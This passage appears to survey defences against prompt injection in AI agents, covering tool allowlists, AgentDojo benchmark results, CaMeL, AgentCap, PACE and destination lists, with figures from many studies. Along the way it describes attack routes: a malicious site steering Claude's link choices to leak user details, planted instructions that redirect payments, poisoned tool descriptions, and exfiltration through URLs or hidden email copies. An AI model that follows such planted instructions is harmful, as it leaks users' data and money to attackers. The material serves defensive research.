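As of June 2026, Anthropic's web fetch tool built its table of permitted addresses from the conversation. Claude could open an address only if it had appeared in a user's message, a result from one of the developer's own tools, or an earlier search or fetch, so it couldn't open one it had made up. Anthropic warned that some risk remained and advised developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that wasn't sensitive.

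The rule was weak because a fetched page could add entries to the table. In July 2026, Willison (2026) described an attack found by Ayush Paul, in which a malicious website got Claude's chat product to follow a series of links it supplied. Claude's choices among those links revealed the user's name, home city and employer. The links all satisfied the rule, but the attacker had written them, which defeats much of the purpose of a fixed table.

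Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. To fix it, Anthropic stopped the tool from following links on pages it had fetched, which presumably makes it harder for Claude to follow up an article's references. The user and the search engine can still supply addresses, so an attacker whose pages appear in search results might learn a little from which ones Claude opens.

### Searching a stored copy of the web

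If none of the agent's page requests leave the provider's network, an outside observer sees the same thing whatever the agent chooses, so the requests leak log2 1 = 0 bits to that observer. OpenAI offers search that works this way in several products by storing copies of web pages and searching those.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* makes the strongest claim. It says that browsing in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people who need extra protection, uses only cached content, so no live requests leave the network OpenAI controls. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* says only that a similar feature for organisations can reduce the chance that queries go to a live outside search provider, depending on how the workspace is configured. A firm that needs certainty would therefore need to check its configuration.

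OpenAI's *Web search*, part of its documentation for building agents, lists a cached mode that doesn't access the live internet, but developers have to choose it because the default is live. Codex on a user's own computer uses a stored index by default, according to OpenAI's documentation from March 2026.

*Indexed Web Search* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a third Codex mode, added in June 2026, that allows live searches but opens only pages that OpenAI's server approves. The formula covers the choice of page in this mode but not the search, because the model writes the query. Whoever runs the search could receive anything the model puts in the query. OpenAI's *Web search* guide for its Responses API recommends running the public search and the private lookup in separate requests when research also uses private records.

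Stored search also makes the agent less useful. Pages may be missing or out of date, especially if they are new, rarely visited or behind a login. OpenAI doesn't promise to refresh a given page by a set time, and it may not be able to show when it stored a copy. The office agent might read last month's release notes and report that a bug is still there after the firm has fixed it.

OpenAI lists popularity among the factors that can affect when it refreshes a page, but doesn't say whether agents' own requests count towards popularity. If they do, a page's owner might learn something from the crawler's visits. Any such leak would probably be small and slow, since many other things affect the crawler's schedule.

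OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that planted instructions can still appear in cached pages or uploaded files and affect the model's answers. The setting is designed to stop data from leaving, which is the final step of a theft, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee that it always will. Data might still leave through connected apps, unexpected combinations of features or new methods of attack. Lockdown Mode also doesn't change network access in Codex, and people with personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat.

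For this reason, the zero-bit result applies only to browsing. If the office agent searched a stored index but could also post comments on the code host, the comments could carry far more information than any choice of page.

### When one choice does the damage

The formula gives a limit on how much information can leave, but a harmful action may need very little information. Suppose the firm adds a fourth entry to the office agent's table, and this entry publishes the latest build to the download server. A choice among four entries carries only 2 bits, but if a planted instruction makes the agent pick the fourth entry before anyone has tested the build, the firm could send a faulty program to all its customers.

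Some entries that are harmless alone become dangerous when combined. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that may use only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An attacker could have it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. The model supplies the file names and destination in that example, but developers can create the same problem with fixed entries if one collects private files in a folder and another publishes that folder.

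Reviewing each entry separately would miss this, and reviewing every sequence becomes impossible as sequences get longer. A table of 64 entries has 4,096 sequences of two choices, which software could test automatically, but more than a billion sequences of five.

Developers can make the review easier by leaving out actions that change anything, as in the office agent's original three entries. Even then, they have to check what each entry does when it runs, because some websites treat a visit to an address as a command, for example to confirm a subscription or start a job. OpenAI's link check confirms only that the address is public.

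OpenAI advises administrators who connect apps to ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode not to allow any write action, even in a trusted app, unless they can confirm that an attacker won't see the result. It considers reading from a trusted app less likely to leak data than writing to it, because writing has side effects that an outsider might see.

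## How far does a list of permitted tools cut successful attacks?

OpenAI's advice to withhold write actions amounts to shortening the agent's list of tools. An agent with a tool for reading email but none for sending it can't email data to an attacker, whatever instructions it comes across. Researchers have measured how many attacks this kind of restriction stops, mostly with AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks.

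### A list chosen before the agent reads anything

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated settings with made-up data. Each has its own tools, ordinary user tasks and attacker goals:

| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Attack cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar and files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (workplace messages and web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
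| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

Each attack case pairs one user task with one attacker goal, which gives 629 cases from 97 user tasks. In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file, while planted text contains an instruction to send as much money as possible to the attacker. Afterwards, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts and mailboxes to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because the planted text might fool it too.

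The researchers ran most of their experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4o. An attacker who knew the user's name and which model the agent ran on succeeded in 47.7% of cases. They then tried several defences, including one they call a tool filter. The model first sees the user's request and the full list of tools, and picks the ones it needs. The software then runs the agent with only those tools. If the user wants a summary of some emails, for example, the model might pick only the tool that reads email. The model chooses before it reads anything an attacker could have planted, so planted text can't add tools to the list. With the filter, the attack success rate fell to 7.5%.

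The filter creates a new allowlist for each task, which makes it much stricter than a fixed list for the whole job. Debenedetti and colleagues chose AgentDojo's tools based on what the user tasks required. A fixed list that supported every task in a setting would therefore have to include all of that setting's tools, and would stop none of these attacks. A firm that writes one list for all of its agent's work should expect less protection than the filter's figures.

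### Attacks that need no extra tool

The filter can't stop an attack that needs only the tools the user's task needs, which is true of 17% of the cases, according to Debenedetti and colleagues. An agent paying a bill needs a payment tool, and a planted instruction can change the recipient. The office agent would have the same problem if an employee asked it to email the release notes to a customer.

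*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) later sorted the same 629 cases by comparing the tools each attack needs with those the user's task needs. Of the attacks, 524 need at least one extra tool and 85 need only the task's own tools. The other 20 are ambiguous, mainly because they call no tool. Together, the 85 and the 20 make up 16.7% of the cases, which matches Debenedetti and colleagues' 17% if they included the ambiguous ones.

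The task's own tools are enough to carry out 42 of the 144 banking attacks (29%) but only 18 of the 240 Workspace attacks (7.5%). A tool list seems to help least when the agent's ordinary work is sensitive, such as moving money.

A rough calculation suggests that the filter stopped most of the attacks it could. If attacks had succeeded at the usual 47.7% rate in the 17% of cases the filter can't cover, and never in the rest, the overall success rate would have been 8.1%. The measured rate was 7.5%. The calculation is rough because some attacks are much easier than others.

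Debenedetti and colleagues point out other weaknesses that AgentDojo hardly tests:

- The model may not be able to choose the tools in advance. If an employee asks the office agent to work through a to-do list in a project file, it can't know which tools it needs until it has read the file.
- A planted instruction can tell the agent to wait. If the user gives it several tasks in one conversation, a later task may bring the tool that the attacker needs.
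- An attacker may only want to change the answer. A hotel could plant text in its listing that makes the agent recommend it, which requires no forbidden tool.

The second weakness probably matters more for current products than for the benchmark, which gives the agent one task at a time.

### What stricter lists cost

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) examines how much protection each additional restriction provides. For each AgentDojo task, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote a plan after reading the user's request and the tool catalogue, but none of the material the agent would later read. The plan listed the permitted tools, limited some of their arguments (such as who may receive a message) and set an order for certain steps.

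Shavit didn't run a new agent under these plans. Ordinary code instead replayed the logs of an old GPT-4o agent and checked each recorded tool call against the plan. Shavit developed the method on 21 of the 97 tasks and used the other 76 for the main results. For comparison, Shavit also recalculated the results of AgentDojo's own defences on those 76 tasks, using logs of agents that had actually run with them:

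| Defence | Type of test | Attack success | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agent ran undefended | 45.7% | 67.1% completed |
| AgentDojo's tool filter | Agent ran with the filter | 6.5% | 69.7% completed |
| Generated tool list | Replay | 10.2% | 16.2% blocked |
| List with argument limits | Replay | 5.5% | 16.2% blocked, 32.9% flagged |
| Full audit | Replay | 3.3% | 31.1% blocked, 40.4% flagged |

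A task counts as blocked if the audit refused at least one of its calls outright, and as flagged if it was blocked or had a call that the audit would send for review. The full audit also checks the order of steps and any calls that reuse values from a rejected call.

The generated list alone prevented 78% of the attacks that had succeeded, and the full audit prevented 93%, so most of the protection came from the list. The rules about order were the least worthwhile addition. Compared with the list and argument limits, the full audit lowered attack success by another 2.2 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of blocked tasks.

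The list blocked ordinary tasks because it was short. The plans permitted an average of 4.1 tools out of 11 to 28, and about 15% of the attack-free runs used a tool that the plan had left out. A longer list would have blocked fewer of these runs, but it would also have given attackers more tools.

Shavit found an easier way to block fewer ordinary tasks, which was to stop checking tools that only look things up in the user's own data. Of the 69 tools in AgentDojo, 44 fit this description, 24 change something or send something out, and one fetches web pages. Exempting the 44 lookup tools lowered the share of ordinary tasks that the generated list blocked from 16.2% to 8.8%. The attack success rate at the harmful step, such as sending a stolen file, stayed at 9.6%.

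When Shavit also exempted the web page tool, attack success at the harmful step under the full audit rose from 2.0% to 5.8%, because an agent can put data into the address it fetches. A firm writing a list by hand could likewise allow lookups freely but restrict any tool that sends or changes data. It would have to classify each tool correctly, since an attack that leaked data through a supposed lookup would pass unchecked.

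Another model can also review the flagged calls. In Shavit's test, GPT-5.2 reviewed them without seeing any tool results, so planted text in those results could not reach it directly. In the one set of plans tested this way, the share of ordinary tasks with a flag fell from 40.8% to 34.2%, while attack success stayed the same. If a person had to handle the remaining flags, they would still be interrupted in about a third of ordinary tasks. Each review by the model took about 3.6 seconds.

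### How far to trust the replay

The replay may overstate the audit's safety, because Shavit assumes that an attack ends once the audit rejects a call, but a real agent might try another permitted tool. The replay probably also overstates how many tasks the audit would cause to fail, because it counts every blocked task as a failure, while a real agent might find another way to finish. The tool filter's results support this second point. The agent completed 53 of the 76 tasks with the filter and 51 without it. A difference of two tasks could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a loss near 16%.

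For the same reason, the table doesn't show that the full audit is better than the simple filter. Shavit doesn't claim that it is, and calls the filter a strong baseline. Shavit's email address is at Silverfort, a security company that may have an interest in the success of such audits. However, the paper reports several results unfavourable to its own method, including that it didn't improve the detection of account takeovers.

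The attacks were also fixed in advance, so nobody tried to write one that would get past the audit. An attacker who knew that the agent could only read files and send messages would choose a goal that required only those actions.

The largest limitation is the agent's age, since the logs came from a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Shavit also ran a live test with GPT-5.2 as the agent, using 10 tasks with two attacker goals each. The planted text reached the agent in all 20 runs, but the agent never followed it, even without a defence. Shavit didn't test the defences on GPT-5.2 because there were no successful attacks to prevent.

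Twenty runs without a successful attack are too few to show that GPT-5.2 is safe. If the runs were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. But the pilot suggests that the 45.7% figure describes a kind of agent that firms would no longer choose. Shavit agrees, and says the results should be read as showing protection for older, more susceptible agents.

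### Tests on other models

Li and colleagues ran a version of the tool filter on four models as a comparison for ToolFence, their own defence. They averaged the results on AgentDojo over six ways of wording the attack:

| Model | Attack success, without and with the filter | Benign utility, without and with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | 21.2%, 1.5% | 66.3%, 48.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5%, 2.1% | 59.8%, 42.3% |
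| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.3%, 2.5% | 74.5%, 54.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.4%, 3.5% | 52.3%, 36.4% |

The filter cut successful attacks by 86% to 93%, similar to the 86% in Shavit's comparison. GPT-4o completed just as many ordinary tasks there, but this filter lowered every model's completion rate by 16 to 20 percentage points.

Part of the reason may be that Li and colleagues changed the filter. In the original version, the agent continues the conversation in which it chose its tools. The software they used rejected such conversations, so they started a new one with the user's task and the list of chosen tools. They don't test whether this made a difference. The models may also have chosen shorter lists than GPT-4o did, or coped less well when a tool was missing. Li and colleagues also had less reason to get the best results from a rival defence than from their own. Their own defence kept attack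 success at zero on all four models and lost only about 2 points of benign utility, mainly by checking argument values as well as tool names.

The filter also did worse on other kinds of attack. In the AgentLAB benchmark, the attacker spreads the planted text over several records, such as emails and calendar entries, so that the harmful step looks like a natural part of the work. Attacks on Qwen3-max succeeded 76.3% of the time without a defence and 40.4% with the filter. The filter also lowered the model's benign utility from 62.4% to 45.3%.

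Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, used poisoned tool descriptions to test a filter meant to choose the tools before the model sees any untrusted text. The attack undermines that plan because the model has to read the descriptions to choose. Shi and colleagues poisoned about 40% of the tools in each AgentDojo setting, mostly ones that tasks rarely use. They added an instruction to each description for the agent to first perform a harmful action with some other tool, such as sending money to the attacker.

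The filter still helped. With GPT-4o as the agent, attack success fell from 42.27% to 10.31%, or from 41 to 10 of the 97 tasks. It probably helped because most of the poisoned tools were irrelevant to the task, so the filter removed them together with their descriptions. The results by setting follow a familiar pattern:

| Setting | Attack success, without and with the filter | Benign utility, without and with the filter |
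|---|---|---|
| Banking | 43.75%, 18.75% | 87.50%, 81.25% |
| Slack | 66.67%, 23.81% | 80.95%, 76.19% |
| Travel | 90.00%, 10.00% | 70.00%, 75.00% |
| Workspace | 5.00%, 0.00% | 77.50%, 57.50% |

More attacks succeeded in banking and Slack, where an attack most often needs only the tools that the task needs. The list could prevent the fewest attacks in Workspace, where only two of 40 succeeded without a defence, but Workspace also had the largest drop in completed tasks, with eight fewer. Across all four settings, benign utility fell from 78.35% to 69.07%.

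One practical advantage of the filter is that the agent has fewer tool descriptions to read. In a separate measurement with a smaller model, Shi and colleagues found that the filter cut the text processed across all the ordinary tasks by about 42%. Every other defence they measured increased it.

These studies agree much more closely on how well the filter blocks attacks than on how much it disrupts ordinary work. On AgentDojo, the filter removed at least three quarters of successful attacks in every test, but the loss on ordinary work ranged from none measurable to 20 percentage points. A firm that wants to use such a filter would need to measure that loss on its own tasks, with its own model.

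### When the model already resists

In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when they tried. Since then, developers have trained models to resist planted instructions. On a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports an attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 of about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

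The two figures are consistent. If each attempt had exactly a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 9.5% of the time. Repetition alone could therefore explain the increase, even if the attackers learned nothing from their failures. For a firm whose agent reads thousands of outside messages, the higher figure may be more relevant, because an attacker can keep sending new messages with almost no effort.

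To see what a list adds, suppose that an attacker targets a share q of the agent's tasks. Let s be the success rate of these attacks without a list, r the share of successes that the list prevents, and b the share of ordinary tasks that it blocks. The number of ordinary tasks blocked for each successful attack prevented is

(1 − q)b / (qsr).

Shavit's generated list had r = 0.78 and b = 0.162. If an attacker targets one task in 1,000, the formula gives these results:

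| Attack success without a list | Ordinary tasks blocked per attack prevented |
|---|---|
| 45.7% (GPT-4o in Shavit's tests) | About 460 |
| 5.5% (Opus 4.7, within 100 attempts) | About 3,800 |
| 0.1% (Opus 4.7, one attempt) | About 210,000 |

This is only an illustration, because the success rates come from different benchmarks, and a list might stop a different share of the attacks that succeed against a newer model. Still, a list that interferes with ordinary work quickly becomes harder to justify as the model improves. The list may be worth having even at 3,800 to one if a blocked task wastes a minute of an employee's time and a successful attack loses the firm its customer database. A list that blocks almost nothing useful is worth having at any of these success rates. That favours short lists for agents with narrow, predictable jobs, and lists that don't restrict lookups.

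Resistance also differs a good deal between models. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers in a July benchmark succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna, which is in the same family as Sol. A firm that moved its agent from Opus 5 to Luna would lose most of that resistance, perhaps without anyone treating the move as a security decision. A list of permitted tools written by people would still apply after the move. If the model writes the list for each task, as in the tool filter, a weaker model may also write a worse list.

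A model's resistance to attack can vary with its setting, so a firm can't rely on a low attack success rate from one setting when it gives the model new tools in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without extra safeguards. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, 57.1% had still succeeded by that point.

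Some of the best results also depend on checks outside the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* notes that the zero success rate for attacks in browser tests holds only with Anthropic's Auto Mode turned on. Auto Mode scans incoming data for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions before they run. It doesn't use a fixed list, but Anthropic is still combining a resistant model with limits on what the model can do.

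Finally, AgentDojo measures only attacks that arrive through content the agent reads during a task. A tool filter would have been little help in the phishing exercise at Anthropic, where the attack was in the prompt that the employee pasted in. The filter has the model list the tools that the user's request needs. That request included reading the credentials and sending them out, so the model would probably have listed the tools for both.

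## What do capabilities and per-call checks add?

A per-call check could have blocked the theft in the phishing exercise at Anthropic even where a tool list would not, because the check also covers argument values, such as the address that would receive the data. Developers can't assume that the software they build on makes this check.

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of three packages for building agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three limit which tools the agent may call. By default, none of them checks the argument values against a policy and refuses the call if they don't match. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions, and the firm can restrict its key, but within those limits the toolkit passes on the amount and customer as the model wrote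 them.

The "capability gates" in the title are tool lists, not capabilities in the older sense, because listing a refund tool doesn't tie it to a particular customer or payment.

The audit covers only the default behaviour of particular versions. Developers can add their own check or require a person's approval, and Stripe's hosted service may make further checks that outsiders can't inspect. But a developer who adds neither has a confused deputy, because the model chooses the account and the firm's key authorizes the change.

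### A permitted tool and a forbidden account

Suppose a payment company collects a shop's takings and pays them into the shop's bank account, and the shop's agent has a tool for changing that account. In Mellafe Zuvic's test, which uses a simulated payment system, a compromised model calls this tool with an attacker's account number. LangChain's default code makes the change because the tool is on the list and the account number has the right format.

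Mellafe Zuvic's own tool, ScopeGate, sits between the model and the tools. It applies these rules in order:

1. Refuse the call if the policy doesn't include the tool.
2. Refuse it if any restricted argument has a value outside its allowed set.
3. For payments and refunds, refuse it unless the amount is a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. For tools that need one, refuse it unless trusted software has supplied an idempotency key, which lets a payment system recognise a repeated request.
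5. Allow the call only if it passes every rule. An error counts as a refusal.

The rule for an ordinary allowlist was name(r) ∈ L. For each restricted argument k, ScopeGate's second rule also requires value(r, k) ∈ A(k), where A(k) is the set of values allowed for that argument. The payout request passes the first rule but fails the second because A(account) contains only the shop's verified account.

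A capability that covers only the verified account would prevent the same change, whereas ScopeGate lets the model write any account number and then checks it.

The allowed set must come from a source the model can't influence. Otherwise, a planted instruction could lead the model to add the attacker's account to the set and then request the change. Mellafe Zuvic bars all model-written content from the policy, even content written before the agent went into service. AgentDojo's tool filter and Shavit's generated plans wouldn't meet this standard, because a model writes the list in both cases.

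### What the ScopeGate tests show

Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 calls that it should refuse, including some with invisible characters or look-alike letters in account names. ScopeGate allowed none of them. An earlier version had allowed a call whose amount was the special value computers use for "not a number". This value never counts as greater than any number, so the rule against amounts above the ceiling didn't block it.

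In a second test, another model spent 40 rounds trying to get past ScopeGate and received the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorized attempts. Nine other attempts were malformed, and ScopeGate allowed two harmless calls.

Comparing a value with a set is an exact operation, so these zeros are more like software test results than a measured attack success rate. They show that one author, who also wrote the policy and the attacks, found no remaining bug. ScopeGate also refused none of 10 legitimate calls, but that is too few to show that such a policy rarely blocks legitimate calls. If the calls were independent, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

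The check matters more with cheaper models. In Mellafe Zuvic's companion test of 27 models, the 12 cheaper ones attempted the unauthorized action 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. A firm might well choose a cheaper model to answer thousands of customers.

### Approving a tool or an exact call

A person can also decide which values to allow. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares two ways of doing this, using software that checks mathematical proofs. In the paper's example, an agent reads an email, Alice approves a reply, and the agent sends it.

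If Alice's approval covers the next use of the sending tool, a planted instruction can make the agent use that approval to send her private data to an attacker. The software then refuses to send her real reply because the agent has already used the approval. If she instead approves the exact message, the software sends only that message.

Even the exact approval leaks a little information to an attacker who can see when messages are sent. Suppose the planted instruction is to send Alice's private data before the reply is due. The software normally refuses, but if the data is identical to the approved reply, the message goes out one step early. The attacker therefore learns whether the two are the same, which is at most one bit. For most firms, this leak would matter much less than the annoyance of approving every message.

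A firm can instead take tools away from an agent when it first reads untrusted text. Dongol proves that if the removal is permanent and covers every tool a planted instruction could use, such instructions can't leak anything that the same agent wouldn't leak without them. The proof assumes, among other things, that each planted instruction causes a single tool call.

The order of steps matters. If an agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then loses its sending tool, it can send the secret before the tool is removed. Removing the tool before the agent reads the secret prevents this, but the agent then can't reply to the email it has just read.

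### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a design that lets an agent act after part of the system has read untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains CaMeL with the example of a user who wants to tell Bob about a meeting. Bob's address is somewhere in the messages of a shared channel.

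1. A planning model reads the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, and writes a short program. The program reads the channel, finds Bob's address and sends him the time of the meeting.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. The interpreter gives the messages to a second model, which has no tools, and asks it for Bob's address. The planning model never sees the messages.
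4. The interpreter stores the address with labels that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that looks at the tool, the arguments and their labels, and either allows or refuses the call.

An instruction in the channel to delete some files can't change the program, because the planning model has already written it. A message there could still make the second model return the attacker's address as Bob's. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a similar example in which the "untrusted" label follows an address from an email into the recipient field. A policy can therefore block private data from being sent to that address, even though it looks ordinary.

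CaMeL's capabilities are labels that describe a value so that a policy can decide how the program may use it. Unlike older capabilities, they don't give access to a resource.

### What CaMeL guarantees and leaves out

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, distinguish protection for a program's calls from protection for the values in those calls. The design they describe guarantees that untrusted text can't change which calls are in the program, their order, or the conditions attached to them. It doesn't guarantee that the values are right, and protection for them depends on the policies.

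Untrusted text can also affect which of the program's branches runs. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and programs for such agents need many branches. For example, a branch might close a cookie notice if one appears. An attacker can put a fake notice in an advertisement, and the program then follows that planned branch and clicks on it.

Policies are hard to apply to these agents because a click at certain screen coordinates could log in, delete data or open a malicious site. Foerster and colleagues left the policies out, and their version kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a test of computer tasks.

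*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, also notes that CaMeL assumes a trusted request and correct policies, and that data may still leak through side channels or through a combination of permitted flows. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) likewise lists trust in the initial prompt and manipulation of the output as gaps. The phished employee's prompt would count as a trusted request, so CaMeL's planning model could write the theft into the program. Only a policy about the credentials or the destination would then stop the theft.

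### How many tasks CaMeL completes

CaMeL's main cost is unfinished work. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, ran it as a comparison for their own defence. They used AgentDojo and a harder successor, AgentDyn:

| Model | AgentDojo tasks completed, without and with CaMeL | AgentDyn tasks completed, without and with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 62.6%, 35.1% | 63.4%, 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.7%, 60.0% | 65.0%, 3.8% |
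| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73.8%, 57.0% | 74.8%, 0% |

CaMeL's developers might get better results, but a drop almost to zero on AgentDyn is consistent with CaMeL's design. Foerster and colleagues say that CaMeL has trouble when the untrusted data itself specifies the steps. For example, if an employee asks the office agent to follow the installation instructions on a web page, the planning model has to write the program without seeing those instructions.

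In the same tests, the most effective group of attacks on AgentDojo still succeeded against CaMeL 0.3% of the time with Qwen, 28.1% with DeepSeek and 36.1% with Luna. Some successes are consistent with CaMeL's guarantee, because attacks that change a value can get past a loose policy. The high rates with DeepSeek and Luna could also come from how Li and colleagues set CaMeL up, so they are weak evidence about its design.

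Checking a policy only at each call can also waste work. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security agent that investigates an alert for a long time and then can't isolate a computer because nobody approved that step. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before it runs and can send it back to the planning model for repair. It can require the program to get approval before isolating a computer. CaMeL's checks during the run still handle rules that depend on actual values.

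### AgentCap's short-lived grants

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system closer to capabilities in the older sense. Separate software checks each tool call the model proposes against a policy. If the call passes, the software issues a signed token for one action on one resource. A second program verifies the token before the tool runs.

In AgentCap's banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one payment. The agent must already hold a valid token for checking the balance. The policy also protects the recipient argument, so AgentCap refuses an account number that appears only in untrusted text, such as a document. If the number also appears in the user's request, the payment can go ahead.

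Tokens are strings, so an agent could copy one into a message. AgentCap ties each token to an agent and a session, and the verifying program checks which agent presents it. An agent can pass a token to a helper only if the policy permits it. The helper's token covers the same action and resource, and its time limit and number of calls can't exceed the original's.

The time limit alone does little against prompt injection, because an attacker's payment takes no longer than a legitimate one. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao make the same point about earlier systems that rely on expiry and rate limits. The check on where the recipient came from provides more of the protection.

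They tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another collection of simulated attacks:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without and with AgentCap | Loss of benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6%, 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2%, 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0%, 0% | 5.9 points |

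The result for GPT-5.4 without defenses contrasts with Shavit's pilot, in which GPT-5.2 resisted all 20 attacks. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao turned off GPT-5.4's reasoning, which may have made it easier to attack. A firm might also turn reasoning off to save money or time.

Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences could be due to chance. The researchers wrote the policies after reading the benchmark's task descriptions, although they didn't change the policies after seeing the results. A firm can't read all its tasks in advance, so its policies would probably fit less well.

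Some attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because they only aimed to change the agent's answer, which a check on tool calls doesn't cover. Others succeeded because the policy left an argument unprotected or didn't mark a field as untrusted, even though the verifying program worked as designed.

AgentCap also lowers an agent's trust score after each refusal and, by default, blocks the agent from using its tools after three refusals in a row. This limits an agent that keeps probing for gaps, but an attacker may also be able to stop the agent working by planting three instructions that each lead to a refusal.

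### What PACE checks before a call

PACE, the defence by Li and colleagues, also turns the user's request into limited permissions, which text written by the model can't widen. Before each call, it then traces whether untrusted or protected data could have reached a risky action, and checks whether the user's request authorizes what the call would actually do.

The researchers prove their guarantees for a strict version, in which the final action has to satisfy both checks. Their experiments use a looser version, which can restore a call that the tracing check blocked if the request authorizes it. A test on selected cases shows why they might prefer it:

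| Version tested on AgentDojo cases | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Tracing check only | 0% | 13.6% |
| Authorization check only | 0% | 64.6% |
| Full tested version | 0% | 67.2% |

The tracing check alone blocks most ordinary work, because untrusted text can legitimately affect an action. When the office agent emails a customer about the release notes, for example, text from the code host should affect the email. The authorization check therefore has to distinguish the email the employee wanted from one an attacker wanted.

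On the whole AgentDojo benchmark, PACE cut the success rate of the most effective attacks from 48–100% to 0–8.1%, depending on the model, while the share of completed tasks fell by less than 3 percentage points. It did worse on a strengthened version of InjecAgent, where 30.8% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna still succeeded, compared with 50.5% without a defence. It also reduced task completion more on the selected AgentDyn cases, from 66.7% to 33.3%.

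Li and colleagues then let an attacker revise its planted text after each failure. The attacker reached 21 of its 30 goals when there was no defence and none when PACE was used. Because the test had only 30 goals, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11.4%. The researchers chose only goals that the user's request didn't authorize, so the test didn't cover attackers who want something the request permits.

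PACE can recognise a secret after some standard changes of encoding, but may miss one that the model has paraphrased, translated or split up. The authorization check can still refuse an unauthorized recipient in those cases, because it doesn't need to recognise the secret.

### Is a destination list enough?

If that is right, a rule about the recipient might make inspection of the message unnecessary. In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) tell a model that writes policies that a list of authorized destinations is the "correct and SUFFICIENT" defence against exfiltration when the user's request names the destination. They reason that private data can't reach an attacker if it can go only where the user asked.

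Suppose an employee asks the office agent to email the release notes to Ana, a customer, and gives her address. The policy lets the agent send the email only to that address. If a planted instruction tells the agent to email the customer list to an attacker, the software blocks the email however well the attacker has disguised the list, so the claim is right about this route.

The same instructions leave other routes open. Under them, the model restricts only the main recipient of an email, because the software can't handle rules for the copy fields, so an email to Ana with a hidden copy to the attacker would satisfy the rule. The model also leaves web visits unrestricted when the request names no address. The agent could then put the customer list into a web address, as the agent in *Silent Egress* did with its secret. Summers and colleagues leave such visits to a separate layer of checks,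 so even their own system doesn't rely on the destination list alone.

The claim also assumes that Ana is entitled to whatever the agent sends. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that emails a user's schedule to the user's boss, where text planted in the calendar can change the body of the email. The office agent could likewise send Ana another customer's bills, which is still exfiltration even though the user named her as the recipient.

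Dongol gives a case in which the attacker is the authorized recipient. Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, and the agent also has access to a private reset code. An attacker requests a meeting and plants an instruction to include the code in the reply. A destination rule allows the reply because the attacker is the person the agent is supposed to answer.

A destination list is therefore enough only if it covers every field and tool that can send data, and if the named recipient is allowed to have everything the agent can read. The firm could meet the second condition by giving the agent only the release notes for this task, but it would then rely on a limit on reading as well as the limit on sending.

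The benchmark results don't test the claim separately, because the system also uses other rules and sometimes uses a language model to look for planted instructions. Summers and colleagues report that with all of these in place, no attacks on AgentDyn succeeded with one open model, which completed 61% of its tasks. Across four benchmarks, average attack success fell from 30–74% to 0.2–14%.

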